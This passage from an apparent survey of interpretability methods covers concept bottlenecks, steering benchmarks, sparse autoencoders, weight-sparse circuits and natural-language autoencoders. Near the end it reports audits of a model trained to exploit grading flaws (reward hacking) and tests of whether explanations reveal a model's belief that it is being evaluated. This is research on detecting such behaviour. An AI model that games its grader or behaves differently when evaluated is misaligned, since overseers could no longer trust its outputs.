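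Two features of the comparison favour the ordinary network. First, the bottleneck models were all trained jointly, although Koh and colleagues had found that independently trained models respond best when a person corrects every concept. Second, the x-ray task's label is whether the radiologist's report contains any finding, and its concepts are 13 other labels from the same report, most of which are presumably findings themselves. Correcting all 13 nearly determines the answer, so a doctor who had done that would have little need for the model. It also makes the untouched network's failure more striking.

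The results were closer for reading the concepts. On the x-rays, the probe scored 0.743 and the bottleneck model 0.744 on the measure in the table. The bottleneck model did better, with 0.224 against 0.170, on a measure that is more sensitive to false alarms when findings are rare.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

The usual test of control over a language model is whether someone can make it write about a chosen concept, because it has no short list of labels to predict. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this for 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma models, with two and nine billion parameters. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, fluency and whether it still followed the user's instruction. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The detection measure is the same as in the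 table above.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning of hidden vectors (LoReFT) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning with small added matrices (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average hidden vectors | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
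| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe is among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose a better autoencoder feature likewise raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A classifier that only counted the words in each passage reached 0.914 on detection, so a method can evidently do well on this test without revealing much about the network.

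Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain part of the gap by distinguishing features that respond to the input from features that affect the output. One feature in an early layer was active on the word *primary*. Turning it up made the model write "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". A feature in a later layer promoted the word *hair*, and turning it up produced a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Features that do both well are rare. To find features useful for steering, Arad and colleagues turn each one up once after a neutral phrase and measure whether the expected words become more likely.

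Keeping only features that passed this test raised the larger Gemma model's steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (an 86% gain) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (21%). The paper describes the gain as two- to threefold, but that is relative to the lower scores in *AxBench*, not the researchers' own unfiltered features. The filter doesn't help with concepts whose features failed the test, because it discards those features.

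*From Input to Output* (2026) takes this into account by measuring steering across different shares of concepts kept. It selects features using descriptions of what activates them and what they cause. Averaged over those shares, its steering was 23.2% better than with no filter and 30.5% better than with Arad and colleagues' filter. Their filter therefore did slightly worse than no filter in this test, which used the smaller Gemma model. Results with other models vary too. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that a different filter raised the average score for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.171 to 0.399.

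Poor labels are another part of the problem. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features with tags that Stack Exchange users had given their own posts, such as *baseball*, and kept the 50 best matches in each forum. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench* on several forums, and dropping the test of output effects made only a modest difference. Prompting still worked better, and it also improved with the new labels, probably because *baseball* is easier to write about than a typical machine-written description. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it mainly useful for checking whether a feature's label is right.

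That check is necessary because a score computed without an intervention can be badly wrong about a feature's effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that the coefficients used to pick out features were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering with them. The coefficient and the effect had opposite signs for between 21% and 50% of the pairs tested.

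Results for image models are broadly similar. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. For each feature, they scored how well it matched a named concept. They then gave a blank white image to a language model that uses this encoder, switched the feature on, and asked the model what the image showed.

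| | Easy to steer with | Hard to steer with |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Not readable | 25.0% | 36.3% |

The cutoffs are the average scores, so a stricter or looser standard would change the percentages. If whether a person can name a feature were unrelated to whether it controls the output, about 17% of features would have both properties. The actual figure is 18.8%, so knowing that a person can name a feature barely helps predict whether it will control the output.

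Many concepts also had no feature in the autoencoder, which covered 96% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts but only 28% of 20,000 common English words. Kulkarni and colleagues deleted the least useful features and trained a set of named concepts, chosen in advance, in their place. This improved readability by 32.1% and steering by 14.5% on average.

### Fewer connections to trace

A network could also be easier to inspect if each part had fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code at OpenAI, setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

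They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, which is the smallest set of parts that still does the task when every other part is frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting the circuit and keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

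One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and every step can be explained without a probe. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

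A circuit of 7 nodes and 4 connections counts how deeply a Python list is nested. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Reading this mechanism led the researchers to expect that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

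The examples are among the simplest available, and each still took a researcher about a day. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified version add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task beforehand. Some neurons also have several functions.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of equal ability, both to train and to run, which is a far larger penalty than for any named vocabulary described so far. Madsen and colleagues, for example, report that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of comparable open models. But these sparse circuits run all the way from the input to the output, unlike Steerling's concepts.

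Since nobody will build a leading model this way, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model of only four layers. They connected the two with "bridges" that translate between their hidden vectors at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar edit for a second task had a weaker effect. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

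### Putting internal states into words

The newest tools produce English descriptions instead of features and circuits. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models, called oracles, trained to answer questions about another model's hidden vectors, which are inserted into the oracle's prompt beside the question. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a hidden vector represents from what an oracle can put into words, and examines oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A concept may therefore be present even if the oracle doesn't mention it.

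A question can also suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser $V$ turns a hidden vector $h$ into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor $R$ has to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training minimises

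$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

For three Claude models, the rebuilt vectors captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

As in neural module networks, this loss would let the two copies develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on Claude-written summaries of the text, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalisers produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. When the summaries were used, paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French worsened reconstruction only slightly, so the words seem to carry their ordinary meaning.

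The researchers had a language model check the claims in the explanations about the text being processed, and a substantial share were false. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training while reconstruction kept improving, which suggests that the reconstruction score is a poor guide to the explanations' accuracy.

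*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a false description can work as well as a true one for rebuilding a vector, because the text only has to distinguish that vector from others. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on a released model, using the reconstructor to score how well different texts matched a given hidden vector. The right explanation scored higher than explanations of other vectors in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points.

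Denamganaï treated the verbaliser's own explanation as the true one, although it may have contained other errors. The changed claims were also about the conversation, which anyone can check. Claims about what a model believes or intends are harder to test, and those are where such a tool would be most valuable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to test claims about one belief, that the model is being evaluated. Explanations mentioned evaluation more often on real tests than in ordinary use, and generally less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same pattern would appear if the hidden vector only encoded how artificial a prompt looks.

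Editing the explanation tests whether what it describes affects the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the explanation to describe a mouse, converted both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's hidden vector. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. A person can write an edit in plain English, but it won't always work. Unlike the language model in a phoneme pipeline, Claude never receives the corrected text.

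The method has nevertheless been useful in practice. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations kept describing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. They also had automated auditors investigate a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in how its answers would be graded. With the verbaliser, auditors could find the root cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so some of what it wrote may have come from what it had already learned from the training documents and not from the vector it was given.

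### What a built-in interface still adds

A network with a built-in interface therefore has no general advantage in correcting concepts over one retrained to accept corrections. For steering, prompting beat the internal methods both with and without a concept layer. The measured advantage of an interface is clearer when engineers want to exchange parts. None of the tools in this section would let two separately trained speech recognisers swap encoders. Bridges come closest, but Gao and colleagues had to train the sparse model to fit its partner.

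No study has yet compared people looking for the same fault with and without an interface, which is the comparison that matters most for inspection. Gao and colleagues' day of work per circuit and the automated audits give only a rough idea of the effort involved.

An engineer might still want an interface, for example in a self-driving car. Suppose the car's perception network sends its planner a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, plus hidden vectors for whatever the list omits, such as a pedestrian's gesture. The engineer can train the whole system jointly, so that perception learns which details matter for planning, and still use a loss that trains the list to match labelled objects. But deleting a cyclist from the list might not change the planned route, because information about the cyclist could also reach the planner through the hidden vectors.

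The list is still useful. The engineer can compare it with where the objects really were, and can test the planner in a simulator that generates objects instead of camera images, provided the planner can run without the vectors. A separate program can also reject any route that passes through an object on the list. This check depends only on whether the list is correct, not on how the planner chose the route. A probe could supply a similar list from a fully end-to-end model, but the engineer would have to validate the probe again each time the network was retrained.
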